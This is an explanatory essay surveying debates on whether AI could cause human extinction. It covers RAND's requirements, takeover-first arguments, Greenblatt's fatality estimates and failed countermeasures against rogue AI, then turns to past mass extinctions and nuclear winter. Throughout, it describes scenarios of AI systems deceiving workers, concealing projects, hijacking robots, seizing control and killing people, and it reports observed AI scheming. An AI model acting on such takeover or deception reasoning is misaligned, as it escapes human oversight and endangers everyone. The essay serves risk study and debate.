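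The last requirement matters most because killing most of humanity would not cause extinction. Before society collapsed, an AI could use human workers who did not know what they were helping it do. Afterwards, nobody would run the power stations, deliver fuel or replace broken computers. The survivors would be the hardest people to reach, so the AI would have to search islands and remote valleys while its own equipment was failing. The team acknowledge that a later natural disaster might kill the weakened survivors without further action by the AI, but the AI could not count on one.

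Long-lived gases are a partial exception. Once released, they would keep heating the planet even if every computer stopped. The Sociable lists large-scale manufacturing, concealment and the aim of extinction as requirements for this scenario, but does not mention operating without people. An AI that did not need to outlast its victims might therefore need to meet only three of the four requirements, if it could make enough gas.

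Splitting the task into four requirements can also make it look less likely than it is, because the requirements are linked. An AI that could deceive skilled people could use them to get control of physical systems, and robots that could seize a port might also be able to run a power station. If an AI had a 30% chance of meeting each requirement, its chance of meeting all four would be only 0.8% if they were independent, but 30% if a single advance supplied them all.

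### Winning control first

The Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit that tries to inform the public about threats to human survival, objects that the study starts at the wrong point. In *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025), it argues that an AI would not have to kill everyone to take power. It would only have to show enough strength, and disable enough of the opposition, for people to give up. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any means, over any length of time.

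The Observatory's example is the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940. The bombing killed about 1,150 of the Netherlands' nine million people, or about 0.01%, and the country then surrendered. The Observatory adds that an AI might not need force if it could manipulate what people believe, or steal money from banks and hire people to do whatever it needed.

The percentage is too low because it leaves out everyone who died elsewhere in the invasion. The Dutch also had reason to expect that most of them would live if they surrendered. People who knew that surrender meant death would be more likely to fight on, though an AI could lie about its intentions.

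The occupation that followed supports the Observatory's argument better than the surrender does. With control of the police, the railways and the population registers, the Germans and their collaborators murdered about three-quarters of the country's Jews. Thousands survived in hiding until the occupation ended after five years, but an AI that held power permanently would have unlimited time to find people in hiding.

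Most of RAND's requirements would be easier for an AI to meet if it already ruled. It would command the physical systems and could give orders openly. It could also keep people working in its mines and power stations until it had machines to replace them. It would still eventually need to manage without human help, and it would still need a reason to kill everyone.

The Observatory's argument also depends on how long control lasts. Suppose a ruling AI had a 0.1% chance each year of wiping out humanity. If nobody could ever remove it, the chance of extinction would be 63% after a thousand years and would keep rising. If people had a 1% chance each year of regaining control, the chance that extinction came first would be about 9%. The AI's control would have to be almost perfectly secure for it to have billions of years to carry out its plan, as a commenter defending the Observatory wrote that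 it would.

This disagreement affects what governments should do. Vermeer opposes shutting down AI development because people highly value its likely benefits. He would rather reduce the number of nuclear weapons, restrict potent greenhouse gases, improve pandemic surveillance and invest in AI safety research. The first three would make an attack harder while people still governed themselves, but would do little to protect them once they had lost control.

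RAND's researchers disagree about the danger. On an earlier panel, described in The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, two of them thought AI was not currently an irreversible threat, and one cited humanity's past resilience. Two others, Benjamin Boudreaux and Jeff Alstott, thought AI did threaten humanity's future, through extinction and in other ways. Moon has since turned to the loss of control. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) recommend that organisations check whether they could restore human decision-making if necessary, which would mean keeping people who still have the expertise to do it.

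### Does the objection need a workable method?

The Observatory also asks why an AI much smarter than the RAND team would limit itself to the three methods they chose. It sees their approach as an attempt to predict such an AI's plans.

A commenter replied that even a superhuman AI would have a limited set of tools, and that the critics should first name a strategy that would work. He also accused the Observatory of changing the question, since RAND had deliberately limited its study to ways of causing extinction. The Observatory's supporter answered that an AI ruler could, for example, order one part of the population to kill another, or have a small group make weapons under a false pretext. Past genocides have used such methods, but they do not explain how the ruler would find the last few thousand people, including those who had agreed to do the killing.

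*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) goes further towards an answer by classifying ways AI could lead to the death of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman present these outcomes as preventable and hope to build public support for preventing them. Their category is broader than RAND's, because a disaster that killed "almost all" humans could leave several hundred thousand people alive, which RAND would not count as extinction.

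Mirror bacteria, which are still hypothetical, are a more specific candidate. If the warning about them is right, the AI would not have to send drones after isolated people, and the bacteria would not infect its computers. They could therefore remove the obstacle that RAND's verdict about disease is mostly based on.

Neither side can fairly put the whole burden of proof on the other. The RAND team's hypothesis covers any tool an AI might have, so three examples cannot establish it. To show that extinction is achievable, the Observatory needs to do more than say that a superintelligence would find a way. Any method has to reach people everywhere they live, and ÓhÉigeartaigh adds that it must also overcome their ability to learn about the threat and respond. These limits would apply to an adversary of any intelligence, though a more intelligent one would be better at getting around them.

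### Agents and robots since the study

AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, have improved a great deal since May 2025. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that researchers are working on ways to lower the risk, such as kill switches for rogue agents, while investors press the leading AI companies to build quickly.

More capable agents could weaken the requirement for persuasion and concealment. Vermeer notes in Scientific American that developers have already observed that AI can scheme and deceive. But deceiving a few people briefly is much easier than hiding a worldwide project. An AI secretly making greenhouse gases would have to go undetected for years.

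The aim of causing extinction may be the easiest requirement to meet, because a person could give the AI that aim. Axios warns that powerful free models could help bad actors. The Observatory agrees with RAND's decision to study what an AI could do, because an AI capable of taking control would be dangerous whether its aims came from faulty training or a malicious user.

Robots could give an AI more control of the physical world. In *Averting a Robot Catastrophe*, Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn that millions of robots, including driverless cars and drones, may one day be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. In their example, hijacked robots carry explosives to oil and gas tanks near the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach, while driverless vehicles block the roads to keep emergency crews out. About a million people live or work in the area, and the ports handle a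 third of America's container shipping.

Such an attack would be a national disaster, but it would not come close to causing extinction. The robots would only have to crash, block roads and deliver explosives, which is far easier than maintaining an electricity grid or a chip factory. Vermeer and colleagues worried most about robots that combine mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing power to run an advanced AI. They thought such a robot was plausible in the near future, but in September 2025 many technical problems remained and the market for humanoid robots was still young. They suggested allowing software updates only at authorised, wired charging stations, so that an attacker could not remotely take over a whole fleet while it was working.

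These developments have therefore weakened AI's dependence on people less than any other requirement. That dependence protects humanity only to a degree, because people may not be able to use it to stop an AI. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three emergency measures against a rogue AI that has spread around the world: damaging electronics with nuclear explosions high above the ground, shutting down the internet, and releasing another AI to hunt it. Vermeer concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

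Disabling an AI with electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions would be hard. One explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even a strong pulse might not destroy the machines the AI depends on, since a windowless building with metal walls cuts the pulse's strength tenfold. The explosions could also wreck the power grid that people needed to survive, and other nuclear states might mistake them for the start of a war. An AI with shielded robots and backup copies might recover faster than its opponents.

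*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a RAND exercise called "Robot Insurgency", in which participants acting as the US president's senior security advisers had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Such an exercise can reveal gaps in a government's plans, but it provides no evidence that an AI could survive the collapse of human society.

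Companies have strong commercial reasons to build the machines that would make this possible, because robots that can do general physical work could fill expected labour shortages. These robots might also leave people less able to recover from an attack. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over maintaining infrastructure, too few trained people may be left to repair it when the robots fail or turn against their owners.

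## Whether anyone would survive an AI takeover

Suppose misaligned AI systems took over, so that they held effectively all power and people could not take it back. Human survival would then depend mainly on what the AIs did with the planet and whether they had a reason to leave people on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that everyone would die. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Other researchers who fear a takeover think that many people, perhaps most, would survive it.

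### Why an indifferent AI would kill people

*Resources for Chapter 5*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, makes two central points: humans are almost never the most efficient solution to a problem, and an AI is unlikely to care about us even a little. Yudkowsky and Soares do not assume that the AI would hate anyone. Soares told the podcast Clearer Thinking that if AIs use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect".

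MIRI's *The Problem* (2025), written independently of the book, describes how this could happen. People need air, water, food and sunlight, and an AI could use the same matter and energy for something else. People could also threaten the AI by building a second superintelligence with different aims. Even if people posed no threat, an AI might build machinery so quickly that the waste and heat made Earth uninhabitable within a few months.

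In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that the plentiful matter and energy elsewhere in the universe would not protect Earth, because an AI could take both. If it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze even if the AI never touched the planet. He also thinks that killing people would be easier than watching them forever in case they built a competitor. A commenter replied that guarding each person with several superintelligences would take few resources compared with keeping that person alive. If so, this motive for killing people matters most while the AI is still fairly weak.

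People might also hope to survive by making themselves useful. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Yudkowsky gives an example in which two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country and from 50 to 45 in the other.

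But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing, and does not show that the weaker partner produces enough to pay for the land and food it uses. Horses could still pull carts after the car arrived, but their work was no longer worth the cost of their hay, and their numbers fell sharply. Most of the horses that remain are alive because some humans like having them around. Similarly, trade would protect people only while an AI could not get more from the same resources by using machines.

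### The cost of sparing humanity

A superintelligence would need very little of its energy to keep people alive. By Yudkowsky's figures, Earth receives about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that collected all the rest would give up less than a billionth of the Sun's energy. Feeding people would take far less. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 gigawatts, roughly 1/200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth.

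Leaving Earth its sunlight would take only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output, but Yudkowsky does not think an AI would spare anyone for that reason. He compares the AI to Bernard Arnault, the French billionaire, whose fortune he puts at $170 billion. The same fraction of that fortune is $77, and Arnault will not give a stranger $77 just because he can afford it.

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, replied to Soares with a similar calculation but argued the opposite. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people collectively spend far more than that on protecting the environment, avoiding harm to strangers and respecting gods they doubt exist. He guesses that a takeover would have about a 50% chance of killing billions of people, but he does not think total indifference would be the most likely reason.

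The two comparisons are compatible. Arnault would not spend $77 on a purpose that means nothing to him, but he could easily spend it on one he cared about slightly, as Yudkowsky himself says. Christiano disagrees with Yudkowsky and Soares about how likely an AI is to have even a slight preference for human survival. Christiano thinks preferences form in messy ways, so a mind that grew up among humans could easily end up caring a little about them. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that picking up concerns from one's surroundings is a human quirk, perhaps a result of peer pressure and our tribal past.

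### Killing to gain or keep power

Redwood Research is a non-profit that studies how to keep misaligned AI under control. In its *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if AI takes over, about 50% of people would die on average and the chance of human extinction is around 25%. He calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative. His estimates come from considering three causes of death separately.

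AIs might kill people to help them take over. Greenblatt thinks this could kill anywhere from almost nobody to most of humanity. A weaker AI would be more dangerous in this respect because it would have more trouble securing victory while its opponents were alive. If it gained only partial power, it might then kill most of the remaining people to protect its position. Failed takeover attempts by other AIs could also kill many people, and the more rogue AIs there were, the more likely one of them would benefit from something like a pandemic.

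Killing could also make a takeover harder, because an AI might need human allies for a while and mass murder would drive them away. Greenblatt guesses that the struggle for power would kill about 25% of people on average and carry a 5% chance of extinction, assuming that industrial expansion did not kill everyone. Extinction is plausibly much less likely than mass death because an AI has to break organised resistance to win, but gains little by hunting down villages that cannot threaten it.

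### Dying as a by-product of industry

Greenblatt agrees with Yudkowsky and Soares that AIs with full power and no motive to keep people alive would kill everyone, probably through industrial growth. The AIs might boil the oceans with waste heat or take the planet apart for materials. But he thinks they would probably have some motive to keep people alive, and that a very small one could be enough.

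For the AIs, the main drawback of sparing people would be delay. They would have to build shelters and move people into them, or slow down until the work was done. Greenblatt thinks this would probably take less than a month and very likely less than a year. A superintelligence could go on collecting resources from other galaxies for billions of years, though the expansion of the universe gradually carries some of those galaxies out of reach. For comparison, one month is about one part in 120 billion of ten billion years. He estimates that the AIs would lose well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually use.

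Christiano gives two reasons AIs might keep people alive. They might care a little about people, or someone else, such as an alien civilisation they meet later, might reward them for it. He includes acausal trade in the second reason. This is a proposed kind of bargain between parties that cannot communicate, in which each acts on what it predicts the other would do. In his example, a civilisation that had kept control of its own AI could simulate worlds in which an AI believes it has won, and reward that AI if it treats the losers kindly. An AI that could not tell whether its own world was a simulation might then spare people in the hope of a reward.

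Greenblatt puts the chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to protect people at 85%. He gives a 20% chance that this motive would fail to protect people, which leaves about a 70% chance (0.85 × 0.8) that it would succeed. He also allows a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people. This cuts the chance of failure to about 15% and raises the chance of success to 72%. After also allowing that some AIs might not want rapid growth, he estimates a 25% chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

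That 15% is also the chance that the AIs have no motive to spare people, so doubting the motive changes the answer a lot. One reader who otherwise liked the analysis put the chance of any such motive at no more than 10% to 15%, which would mean that industrial expansion ends humanity in about 85% to 90% of takeovers, leaving aside AIs that don't want to expand. Most of the reader's 10% to 15% came from possible trade with aliens. The reader considered even this unlikely to save people, because the aliens would have to want humans in particular and not be just as satisfied with a trillion other happy beings.

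Greenblatt tentatively estimated that about 60% of his confidence in a motive to spare humans comes from trade and 40% from the AIs' own preferences. Trade is the weaker of the two reasons. We have no evidence that suitable aliens exist, and Soares says acausal arguments of this kind have seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at them closely. The argument from preferences has at least one example to support it, since humans are intelligent creatures that sometimes give up a little to spare weaker ones.

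### Killing as an aim, and the total

AIs might also want people dead, or want to change them in ways that amount to killing them. Training constantly exposes AIs to humans, so they might develop strange preferences about what humans should be like. Greenblatt gives the example of an AI that rewires everyone's brain so that they approve of it. He thinks such motives are unlikely, because an AI that reflected on its aims would probably settle on ones less specific to the people now alive. He gives such motives an 8% chance of causing many deaths and a 4% chance of causing extinction.

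| Cause | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people killed |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| Gaining or keeping power | 5% | 25% |
| Wanting people dead | 4% | not given |
| All causes | about 25% | about 50% |

The three chances of extinction add up to 24%, which Greenblatt rounds to 25%. In the other 75% of cases, he expects about 35% of people to die. The average share killed is therefore 0.25 × 100% + 0.75 × 35%, or 51%. He does not derive the 35% in detail, but his other figures give roughly the same result. If humans don't go extinct, industry kills about 16% of people on average and the struggle for power kills about 21%. If the two were independent, they would together kill about 34%.

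The average of 50% combines a one in four chance that nobody is left with a wide range of outcomes in which billions may survive. It does not mean that the most likely result is a world with half its people.

The estimate is also unstable. In an earlier comment under Soares's post, Greenblatt gave a 50% chance that a takeover would kill more than 99% of people, and a two-thirds chance that everyone would die in that case, so the risk of extinction after a takeover was about 33%. He later lowered the chance of more than 99% dying to perhaps 20%, but his 2025 figure for extinction alone is higher, at 25%. These changes honestly reflect how little evidence there is, but they also suggest that 25% is not much more precise than "possible, and less likely than not".

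### When a small motive would fail

Greenblatt's 20% chance of failure covers several problems, including that the AI might be impatient. If it cared much more about this year than next, it could lose far more than a billionth of what it valued through a month's delay. Greenblatt thinks impatient AIs would be less likely to take over, because they would get less out of a victory that took years and would be more willing to accept a deal from humans.

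Competition is a more serious problem. If several AIs were racing to expand and could not agree to slow down, an AI that stopped to build shelters might lose much of its share of resources to the others. A month's delay would matter little to the AIs as a group, since the galaxies would still be there, but it could determine which AI gets them. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly, so he does not expect long fights over resources. On this point, his scenario is better for human survival, because a single AI could wait without losing resources to rivals.

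The AIs might also make a mistake. People and organisations are bad at carrying out tiny priorities that need few resources but are unrelated to their main work. Similarly, an AI might slightly prefer that humans live but never act on that preference. Greenblatt thinks this is plausible but unlikely, since a vast industrial project might handle small things better than a human organisation would.

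A small motive to spare people would not prevent deaths from the other two causes. An AI that cared about people only slightly would still kill them if that improved its chance of winning, because it would lose nearly everything if it were defeated. Suppose that killing a billion people raised its chance of victory by one percentage point. Sparing them would then mean giving up, on average, 1% of what it stood to win, which is ten million times more than a billionth. Slight concern for people would therefore protect them mainly after the AI had won.

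### Few deaths or no survivors

In a response to Greenblatt, John Clark Levin (2026) argues that a superintelligence would probably kill either very few people or nearly everyone. His figures cover all futures with superintelligence, including those without a takeover.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| Extinction, or a tiny fraction of people kept as if in a zoo | 29% |
| Between 1% and 99% of people die | 8% |
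| Fewer than 1% die | 63% |

Levin says that about 89% of people would die on average if a takeover happened. He does not show the calculation, but (29 + 4) ÷ 37 gives 89% if the first two rows cover all takeovers and half of humanity dies on average in the middle row. On this reading, 78% of takeovers end in the first outcome, compared with Greenblatt's 25% for extinction. The calculation also excludes takeovers in which hardly anyone dies. If ten of the 63 percentage points in the last row were takeovers without deaths, the average would fall to 70%.

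The first row gives a single figure for two outcomes, extinction and the survival of a "tiny fraction" of people. If that fraction were one person in a thousand, 8.3 million people would be alive, far more than the species needs to persist. Levin's 29% is therefore an upper limit on his estimate of extinction, and he does not say how much of it he would assign to the zoo scenario.

Levin expects extremes mainly because people would fight back. If they saw the oceans about to boil, they would resist desperately, and either they would win early or the AI would exterminate them to end the threat. He argues that billions would die as a by-product only if the AI cared enough about people to avoid a lethal takeover but too little to mind killing them afterwards. He also expects defences to fail suddenly. Hospitals keep deaths down in a pandemic until they have too many patients, and an army can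 protect civilians until it loses, when a massacre may follow.

Levin uses air crashes to illustrate how rare middling outcomes can be. Most airliner accidents kill nobody. Of the fatal ones, roughly half kill everyone on board, and only a few kill something like 35% or 50%. Few combinations of speed and angle produce forces that kill about half the passengers. Levin thinks that few combinations of ability and intention would likewise lead a superintelligence to kill about half of humanity.

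The comparison to passengers in the same aeroplane is most convincing for a ruined habitat. If Earth became too hot for people, everyone outside a shelter would face the same conditions. The comparison is less convincing for a war or a disease, which reaches people in different places at different times. Epidemics in the Americas killed very different shares of neighbouring peoples, and some people have survived determined attempts at genocide.

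Greenblatt's account also allows for an outcome in which many people die but some survive, without the delicate balance Levin describes. An AI could kill billions if sparing them would make it harder to take power, then spare the rest once it could easily do so, even if it cared about people equally throughout. Levin could reply that the survivors would still be a nuisance, so the AI would kill them too. Their disagreement then depends on whether defeated people would remain a threat. A few million survivors without factories or computers could hardly build a rival superintelligence, but survivors with the knowledge and equipment to do so might give the AI a reason to keep killing.

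Levin adds that an AI might not behave rationally. When current systems defy people, he says, it is usually because they have slipped into a deluded or deliberately malicious character, not because they have calculated the value of distant galaxies. He imagines a superintelligence whose physics experiment overturns its understanding of the world and leads it to kill everyone, even at great risk to itself. Such an AI might ignore how little it would lose by sparing people. But it might also be worse at the long, careful work of finding the last survivors and keeping its own machines running, so irrationality does not clearly make extinction more likely.

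### Whether caring a little would keep people as they are

Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the result would be good even if the AI does care. They explain this in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, a page on the book's website, where they suppose for the sake of argument that an AI spends a millionth or a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want".

One reason is that preferences affect each other. People who want to preserve nature might, if they had the power, remove the parasites that eat animals alive, and so preserve an edited version of nature. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise edit people to suit its other preferences.

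The wish could also mean many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It might hold people to the values of the 2020s for thousands of years, or count all animals nearly equally and build a paradise for nematodes, the most numerous of them. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as examples of the many possibilities, not as predictions.

These examples are better evidence against a happy future than against survival, since in several of them people are still alive, though under conditions few would choose. The objection raises the risk of extinction only if the AI's preferred version of humanity does not include the people who now exist. Soares considers it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans, but he does not count an optimised imitation of humanity as human survival. Greenblatt replies that an AI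 could respect the wishes of creatures that already exist, much as people might leave a weak alien species alone. This kindness is more specific than a liking for human-like things, and the two disagree about how readily training would produce it.

A reader of Greenblatt's notes raised a different problem. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents would spend their whole fruit budget on peaches, not 1% of it on apples. Similarly, an AI could sincerely prefer a world with humans to the same world without them, but still prefer gaining one more galaxy to keeping humans alive. A galaxy may be a tiny share of everything the AI can reach, but it contains roughly a hundred billion stars.

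Greenblatt answered that by a small motive he means a willingness to give up whatever resources human survival actually requires. This makes his argument consistent, but it also makes the 85% a stronger claim than it first appears. If an AI values human survival at a fixed amount, such as the worth of one star, then the more resources the universe holds, the less likely the AI is to give up what is needed. The size of the universe does not matter if the AI is willing to give up a fixed *share* of what it has. People sometimes do this, for example when they give a percentage of their income to charity, but nobody knows whether a superintelligence would.

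### Alive without control

Greenblatt says an AI with a very small motive to spare people could keep them in shelters while it destroyed the biosphere outside, or scan their brains and run them as software (uploading). He thinks preserving Earth would probably still take less than a billionth of the AI's resources, while keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth.

Greenblatt counts an uploaded person as a survivor if they agreed to the upload or would be content with it on reflection. His 25% estimate for extinction could therefore leave out a future with no living human bodies, which many people would call extinction. He does not think this affects the numbers much, because keeping physical humans alive would also take very few resources.

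He also puts a time limit on extinction, counting it only if a takeover leads to the death of every human within 300 years. If a ruling AI had a 0.1% chance of wiping out humanity each year, as in the earlier example, the chance of it doing so within 300 years would be only 26%. If the AI ruled for a thousand years or more, most of the extinction risk would come after his 300-year limit.

The AI could cause human extinction in little more than a century without killing anyone, by preventing births and letting everyone live out a normal life. Greenblatt's earlier estimates under Soares's post explicitly did not count that as killing. His later definition seems to include it, unless people freely chose to die out.

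If people did survive, they would probably have no way to regain control, and most of humanity's possible future would be gone. That would be an existential catastrophe in Greaves's sense. Yudkowsky and Soares call confinement to a "terrarium" a tragedy on a cosmic scale, even if the people inside were happy. Greenblatt expects a much worse future under misaligned AI, whether or not it kills anyone. Axios reports that people in the industry use "p(doom)", their shorthand for the probability of an AI catastrophe, sometimes for literal extinction and sometimes for wider outcomes.

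Greenblatt doubts that people should act much differently if extinction after a takeover is 10% likely rather than 90%, because the future would be much worse either way. Christiano says that a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of billions of deaths is unacceptable. But another commenter under Soares's post objected that most people care much more about whether they and their families will be killed than about who controls distant galaxies, so telling them that death is nearly certain would mislead them if it isn't. Soares thinks many of those people would find on reflection that they care about more than their families, and he does not accept that his warnings are misleading. He agrees that it would be wrong to say "humanity will die" if he meant that people would live on, confined to the solar system with primitive technology, but he considers that outcome unlikely.

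## What each would do to other species

An AI takeover that boiled the oceans would kill whales and oak trees as well as people, while a virus that infected only humans would hardly harm other species. The fossil record gives a scale for comparing these outcomes because it shows how many species past disasters destroyed and which ones survived.

### Five mass extinctions

Nearly every species dies out eventually. In *Has the Earth's sixth mass extinction already arrived?*, Barnosky, Matzke and colleagues (2011) cite an estimate that four billion species have evolved over the past 3.5 billion years and that about 99% of them are gone. New species normally make up for the losses, but in a mass extinction more than 75% of species disappear, typically in less than two million years, and new ones don't make up for them.

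| Mass extinction | Million years ago | Species lost | Proposed causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| End-Ordovician | 443 | 86% | Repeated ice ages, changing sea levels |
| Late Devonian | 359 | 75% | Cooling, then warming; loss of oxygen in deep water |
| End-Permian | 251 | 96% | Siberian volcanoes, warming, acid and oxygen-poor seas |
| End-Triassic | 200 | 80% | Atlantic volcanoes, warming |
| End-Cretaceous | 66 | 76% | Asteroid impact, perhaps after volcanic stress |

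These percentages from Barnosky and colleagues are less certain than they look. Palaeontologists count how many genera (groups of related species) vanished, then estimate from that how many species died. *Forty years later* (Marshall, Reddin and Dunhill, 2023) reports a newer calculation that lowers the end-Permian loss from 96% to 81%. If it is right, the losses in the other four events fall below 75%. In the interview *Mass extinctions, their causes and consequences*, the palaeontologists Douglas Erwin and Shuzhong Shen explain that the fossils come mostly from shallow-sea animals with shells or skeletons. The percentages also leave out bacteria.

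When the asteroid struck, almost all land vertebrates heavier than about 5 kilograms died out, while some small birds, mammals and lizards survived. Larger crocodile relatives and turtles survived in fresh water. In *A new notosuchian crocodyliform from the Early Palaeocene of Patagonia*, Bravo, Pol and colleagues (2025) describe the first known exception among big land animals, a predatory relative of crocodiles that weighed around 300 kilograms. They estimate that its ancestors that lived through the disaster were at least as heavy.

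Luck probably mattered too. Night lizards survived close to the impact site, according to *Night lizards survived the Cretaceous–Palaeogene mass extinction near the asteroid impact* (2025), although they may have had small ranges and few young, traits that usually make extinction more likely. The end-Permian extinction was even harsher. *Distributions of extinction times from fossil ages and tree topologies* cites a count in which only three of 41 genera of therapsids, the group that includes the ancestors of mammals, are known to have survived.

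Humans weigh far more than 5 kilograms, so by size alone we would be among the victims. But we have stored food, fire, clothing and the ability to eat almost anything. A disaster could therefore wipe out most large animals and still leave people alive.

### Why ending all life is so hard

Even the worst of these events left plenty of microbes. Many live in deep rock and around hot vents on the sea floor, where darkness and cold at the surface wouldn't affect them much. Researchers have found life 4.5 kilometres underground and expect it to extend to 5 or 6, according to *Metagenomic analysis of the biofilm community at the oxic-anoxic interface* (2026). Some of these microbes live on hydrogen that forms when water reacts with minerals, so they don't need sunlight even indirectly. The review *Subsurface Life on Earth as a Key to Unlock Extraterrestrial Mysteries* (2025) estimates that underground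 microbes make up about 85% of all microbial life by mass, and puts their upper temperature limit at 122 degrees Celsius.

*The Resilience of Life to Astrophysical Events* (Sloan, Alves Batista and Loeb, 2017) examines what it would take to sterilise a planet like Earth, using tardigrades as the test. These animals, usually less than a millimetre long, can survive 150°C for a few minutes or −20°C for decades. They can also withstand more than a thousand times the radiation dose that kills half the people exposed to it.

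Sloan and colleagues concluded that heat was the easiest way to kill them all. Water absorbs radiation, so a burst strong enough to kill tardigrades on the sea floor would boil the ocean first. The energy needed to heat the ocean is its mass multiplied by the heat capacity of water and the rise in temperature:

*E* = *M* × *C* × *T*

The oceans contain about 1.35 × 10<sup>21</sup> kilograms of water, and each kilogram takes 4,184 joules to warm by one degree. Warming all of it by one degree therefore takes 5.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> joules, and warming it by 100 degrees takes 5.6 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Turning it all into steam would take a further amount roughly five times that second figure.

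American and Russian nuclear weapons have a combined yield of about 2,500 megatons, or 10<sup>19</sup> joules. If all that energy went into the sea, it would warm the water by two millionths of a degree.

An asteroid would need a mass of at least 1.7 × 10<sup>18</sup> kilograms to supply enough heat, well over a thousand times the mass of the one that killed the dinosaurs. Sloan and colleagues know of only 19 asteroids that large, plus a few dwarf planets, and put the chance of such an impact at no more than about 1 in 100,000 over a billion years. A supernova would have to explode within 0.04 parsecs of Earth, and the nearest star that might become one is about 45 parsecs away.

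They acknowledge that evaporating part of the ocean might cause enough warming to evaporate the rest, because water vapour traps heat. This could reduce the energy required by a factor of about 100, but today's nuclear weapons would still fall short by a factor of 500,000.

Tardigrades are a questionable test, since they survive extreme heat only briefly. A long period in hot water would kill them well before the sea boiled, while microbes that tolerate 122°C could survive. Boiling the ocean might not kill microbes in deep rock. Heat takes about 30,000 years to spread through a kilometre of rock, so a short hot spell at the surface would hardly reach them. *Origin of the RNA World in Cold Hadean Geothermal Fields* (2025) cites an estimate that only an object more than 1,000 kilometres across could sterilise Earth, whereas the smallest asteroid in Sloan and colleagues' calculation would be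 about 120 kilometres across.

Earth's history supports the larger figure. More than three billion years ago, an object 50 to 200 times larger than the dinosaur-killing asteroid evaporated part of the ocean and darkened the sky. Drabon, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of a giant meteorite impact on Paleoarchean surface environments and life*, found that the impact probably harmed microbes that lived on sunlight in shallow water but had much less effect on life in the deep ocean. Some microbes flourished for a while, because the impact released phosphorus and its tsunami brought up iron-rich water.

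### Animals in a nuclear winter

A nuclear war cannot sterilise the planet, but it could drive many species extinct. In *Extinction magnitude of animals in the near future*, Kaiho (2022) compared the soot from two possible wars with the soot from the asteroid impact 66 million years ago. From the soot and the cooling it causes, he estimates that a war between India and Pakistan would wipe out 10% to 20% of animal species, and a war between the United States and Russia 40% to 50%. The same method gives 70% for the asteroid.

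He then combined soot with warming, pollution and deforestation. In his "most likely" case, greenhouse gas emissions begin to fall between 2060 and 2080 and the world is 3 degrees warmer by 2100 than in the late 19th century. In his worst case, people do not bring warming, pollution and deforestation under control until the end of this century or later. The table gives the average of his results for sea animals and four-limbed land animals.

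| | Most likely case | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| No nuclear war | 12–14% | 23–33% |
| India–Pakistan war | 17–19% | not given |
| US–Russia war | 28–31% | 43–51% |

A US–Russia war would add 16 to 20 percentage points to the losses Kaiho expects without one. Even his highest total is below both the usual 75% threshold for a mass extinction and the 60% he uses for a major one.

The combined loss of 28% to 31% is lower than the 40% to 50% he gets from soot alone because he averages the results for four causes. Several causes acted together in past mass extinctions, so he treats each one as a separate indicator of the total damage. If soot caused most of the extinctions after the asteroid impact, the average will understate the harm from a nuclear winter.

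Other assumptions push the estimate up. Kaiho bases future deforestation on population forecasts, but leaves it unchanged when he adds a nuclear war. A war that killed five billion people would presumably slow deforestation and cut industrial pollution, so his estimate includes some damage that those people would no longer cause. He also assumes that the war produces as much soot as the more pessimistic climate models predict, and that today's animals would respond to a disaster much as ancient ones did.

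He does not consider that survivors with no harvest would hunt and fish wherever they could. Large animals that breed slowly would suffer most. Many tropical species have never experienced frost, so even a small drop in temperature might endanger them.

Steven Starr forecasts that most large animals would starve. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Nuclear War, Nuclear Winter, and Human Extinction*, he expects up to 180 million tons of smoke to block as much as 70% of the sunlight in the Northern Hemisphere and 35% in the Southern. His forecast sounds worse than Kaiho's because it describes the deaths of individual animals, whereas Kaiho counts species. A species can lose 99% of its members and recover, just as humanity might, so both forecasts could be right if most animals died but enough of each kind survived in the warmer places. Kaiho's figures are too rough to show that this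 would happen, but they are some evidence that a nuclear war would be less destructive than the asteroid.

### A world without people

A disease that killed every human and infected nothing else would directly cause very few other extinctions. The human head louse would disappear, along with germs that live only in humans. Hens and pigs in closed sheds would die of thirst within days, although their species would probably survive in the wild or on open farms. A few species that exist only in zoos would also die out.

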